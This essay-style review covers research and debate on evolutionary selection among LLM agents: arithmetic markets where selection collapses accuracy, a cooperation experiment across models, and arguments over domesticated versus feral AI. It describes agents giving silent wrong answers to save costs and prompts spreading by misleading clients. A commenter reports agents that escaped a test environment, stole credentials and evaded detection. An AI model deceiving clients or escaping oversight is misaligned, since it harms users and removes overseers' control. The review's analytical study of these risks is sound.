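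The analogy is limited because accuracy isn't a moral value and customers usually want it for themselves. A shopkeeper whose accounts are wrong nine times in ten will change bookkeepers once she finds out, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do worse wherever buyers check the work. A market is therefore likely to protect accuracy better than it protects gifts to people who aren't customers.

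The computing charges were also extreme, at three times the fee the average starting agent earned. If a token had cost a tenth of a unit, that agent would have made a profit of 69 units a round, and few agents would have failed. New agents entered only when old ones went bankrupt, so selection would have almost stopped, and agents would have had room in their budgets to keep showing their work.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up market that charges for both errors and tokens. Their final averages suggest how large the error charge would have to be to preserve accuracy. A careful agent that writes 443 tokens and is right 94 percent of the time pays 283 units more for computing than a silent one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10 percent of the time. The careful agent makes 84 fewer mistakes per hundred answers, so it does better only if the charge per mistake exceeds 283 / 0.84,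 or about 337 units. At that charge, it also needs a fee of about 463 units, instead of 100, to break even.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) has a more favourable result about what bankruptcy selects for in another market of prompted agents. Agents bid for the chance to work, and new agents replace those that go bankrupt. The paper proves that when the same situation keeps recurring with the same payoffs, agents that bid more than the work earns them eventually fail, so the surviving bids move towards what the work is worth to the best available specialist. This is useful to buyers, but an agent whose moral commitments reduce what it can earn from a job can't sustain as high a bid, so it loses the auction to a specialist without those commitments.

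### Giving across ten generations

An earlier study shows that the results of selection can depend heavily on the underlying model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of twelve agents play a gift-giving game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half of the agents can give away some or all of what they have, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. Agents end with 10 units each if nobody gives, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything.

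No two agents meet more than once, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. But agents can earn a reputation for generosity, because donors see how much the recipient gave in the previous round and how generous that recipient's own partner had been before that, going back at most three rounds. After each game the richest six agents survive. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the process runs for ten generations.

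Vallinder and Hughes ran five groups of each model, with only one model in each group. Giving rose across generations on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in every run with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in some runs and then crashed. In the tenth generation, one Claude strategy started by giving away 62 percent of its resources and gave less to agents that had been stingy, while one GPT-4o strategy started at 6 percent.

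Even among the Claude groups, cooperation grew in only three of five runs. The first generation in those runs gave away 50, 53 and 54 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two runs where cooperation failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold will inevitably stop giving. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but Frank's model of honesty also has one, since honesty is profitable in it only once enough agents are honest.

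In another version of the experiment, donors could also punish recipients by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini's groups punished in 14 percent of encounters and became poorer.

These results don't separate the effect of selection from changes that arise when new agents copy survivors' advice, because the study had no neutral condition. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the best Claude run, and often less generous in the best GPT-4o run. These differences alone could have made giving rise or fall. There is some sign of selection too, since it favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run.

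The generous agents also had no costly commitment in the sense used here. Their instructions told them to end with as many units as possible and warned them that only the best half would survive, so giving was a way to gain units. No Claude agent shared a group with GPT-4o agents, which might have taken its gifts and given little back. The study does show that the same survival rule can lead to opposite outcomes, because different models produce different strategies for the rule to select from.

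### Is AI development natural selection?

Both experiments meet Lewontin's three conditions by design. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether the AI industry meets them and whether it matters.

Hendrycks thinks the conditions for natural selection are easy to meet, since even a model trained from scratch inherits something from an earlier model if it reuses that model's design and data. He also does not separate artificial from natural selection. Because people mostly choose to build whatever systems keep them competitive, he concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

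In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accepted in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets the conditions, but denied that selfish AI must result. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people decide which members reproduce, and it goes feral when its members reproduce without human control. They expect feral AI to be selfish and driven to dominate. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed systems to be as lethal as possible, just as some people have bred dogs to fight.

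Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition between companies need not erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But airline passengers are themselves at risk when an airline is unsafe. Competition among New York's emissions-testing garages increased fraud, and the harm fell on people other than the customers. As Boudry and Friederich say, their argument holds when customers, regulators or courts make unsafe conduct expensive.

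In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But they worry more about breeder scenarios. In passages that Boudry quotes and answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they point out that farmers selected cows for traits like the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which makes it difficult to control. They add that a company may select for docility while platforms using its model select for engagement or for evading filters.

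Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In his view, many human selectors with different tastes are still breeders, and their variety makes it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type. If a platform breeds systems to be addictive, he argues, the harm comes from people pursuing profit, as with cigarettes. He also says developers respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, so deception makes a model less likely to be kept.

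Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that breeding can go wrong because people judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and tests may not reveal a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry granted the risk in *What Does AI Want?* but noted that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He added that a language model's apparent deception is not aimed at its own interests, because the model's propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

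That last claim fits a model better than a prompt. If owners copy the prompts that earn the most, and a prompt earns more by misleading clients who can't check, then its spread does depend on deceiving them. This doesn't require the prompt to have interests, just as the silent calculators didn't need to want to save tokens.

Both sides want to keep AI systems from replicating in the wild. Boudry expects that some will do so anyway, by accident or on purpose, and that they would be hard to eliminate. But he expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side finally wins.

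A commenter under Boudry's later essay thought the boundary had already collapsed when agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commenter wrote that the agents had stolen credentials, set up many short-lived environments to avoid detection, and kept going over a weekend with no human involved. If so, people had lost control of what these agents did. But going feral would also mean losing control of which models get copied, and OpenAI could still retrain or withdraw its models.

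### When developers choose what to copy

When a developer chooses which models to copy, selection works the same way mathematically, but the developer decides what counts as success. It can refuse to copy a profitable model that cheats, or keep an honest model that earns less. An automatic rule based on profit would do neither.

Such control protects only the traits that the chooser selects for. The arithmetic agents were domesticated by Boudry's criterion, since none copied itself and people had written the rule that decided which prompts survived, but their accuracy still collapsed. Boudry and Friederich describe a similar case in farming, where breeders who didn't understand potato genetics sometimes produced poisonous plants. Their argument against Hendrycks concerns drives for dominance, which may need long, blind selection to evolve. An agent can lose a commitment much more easily.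 A bookkeeping agent could be obedient, harmless to its owner and free of any wish to survive, but no longer check whether its clients' figures are true.

A developer that protects a commitment takes on its agents' handicap. Suppose computing makes up 5 percent of the costs of a silent bookkeeping service, and careful agents use 443 tokens for every 160 that silent ones use. Careful service then costs almost 9 percent more to provide. A developer with loyal customers could absorb this for years, but one in a price war might not, and in that case Hendrycks is right that the freedom to choose can be mostly nominal.

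Whoever picks the prompts also affects how agents behave, even after a developer has chosen the model. Every agent in the arithmetic markets ran on the same unchanged model, but selection among prompts brought accuracy to 94 percent in one market and 10 percent in the other. A commitment trained into the model might be harder to remove. A market that fined agents for refusing to help with fraud would show how many rounds of prompt rewriting it takes to get around such training.

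Regulators could at least find out where selection is happening. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking any system of agents for five properties: automatic creation of new agents, instructions or memories that persist from one agent to the next, ways of varying them, pressures that favour some variants, and access to outside tools and services. The arithmetic markets had all but the last. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record how prompts and models descend from one another. Such records would have shown one founder's descendants taking over the token market, but someone would have had to check the answers to notice that they were wrong.
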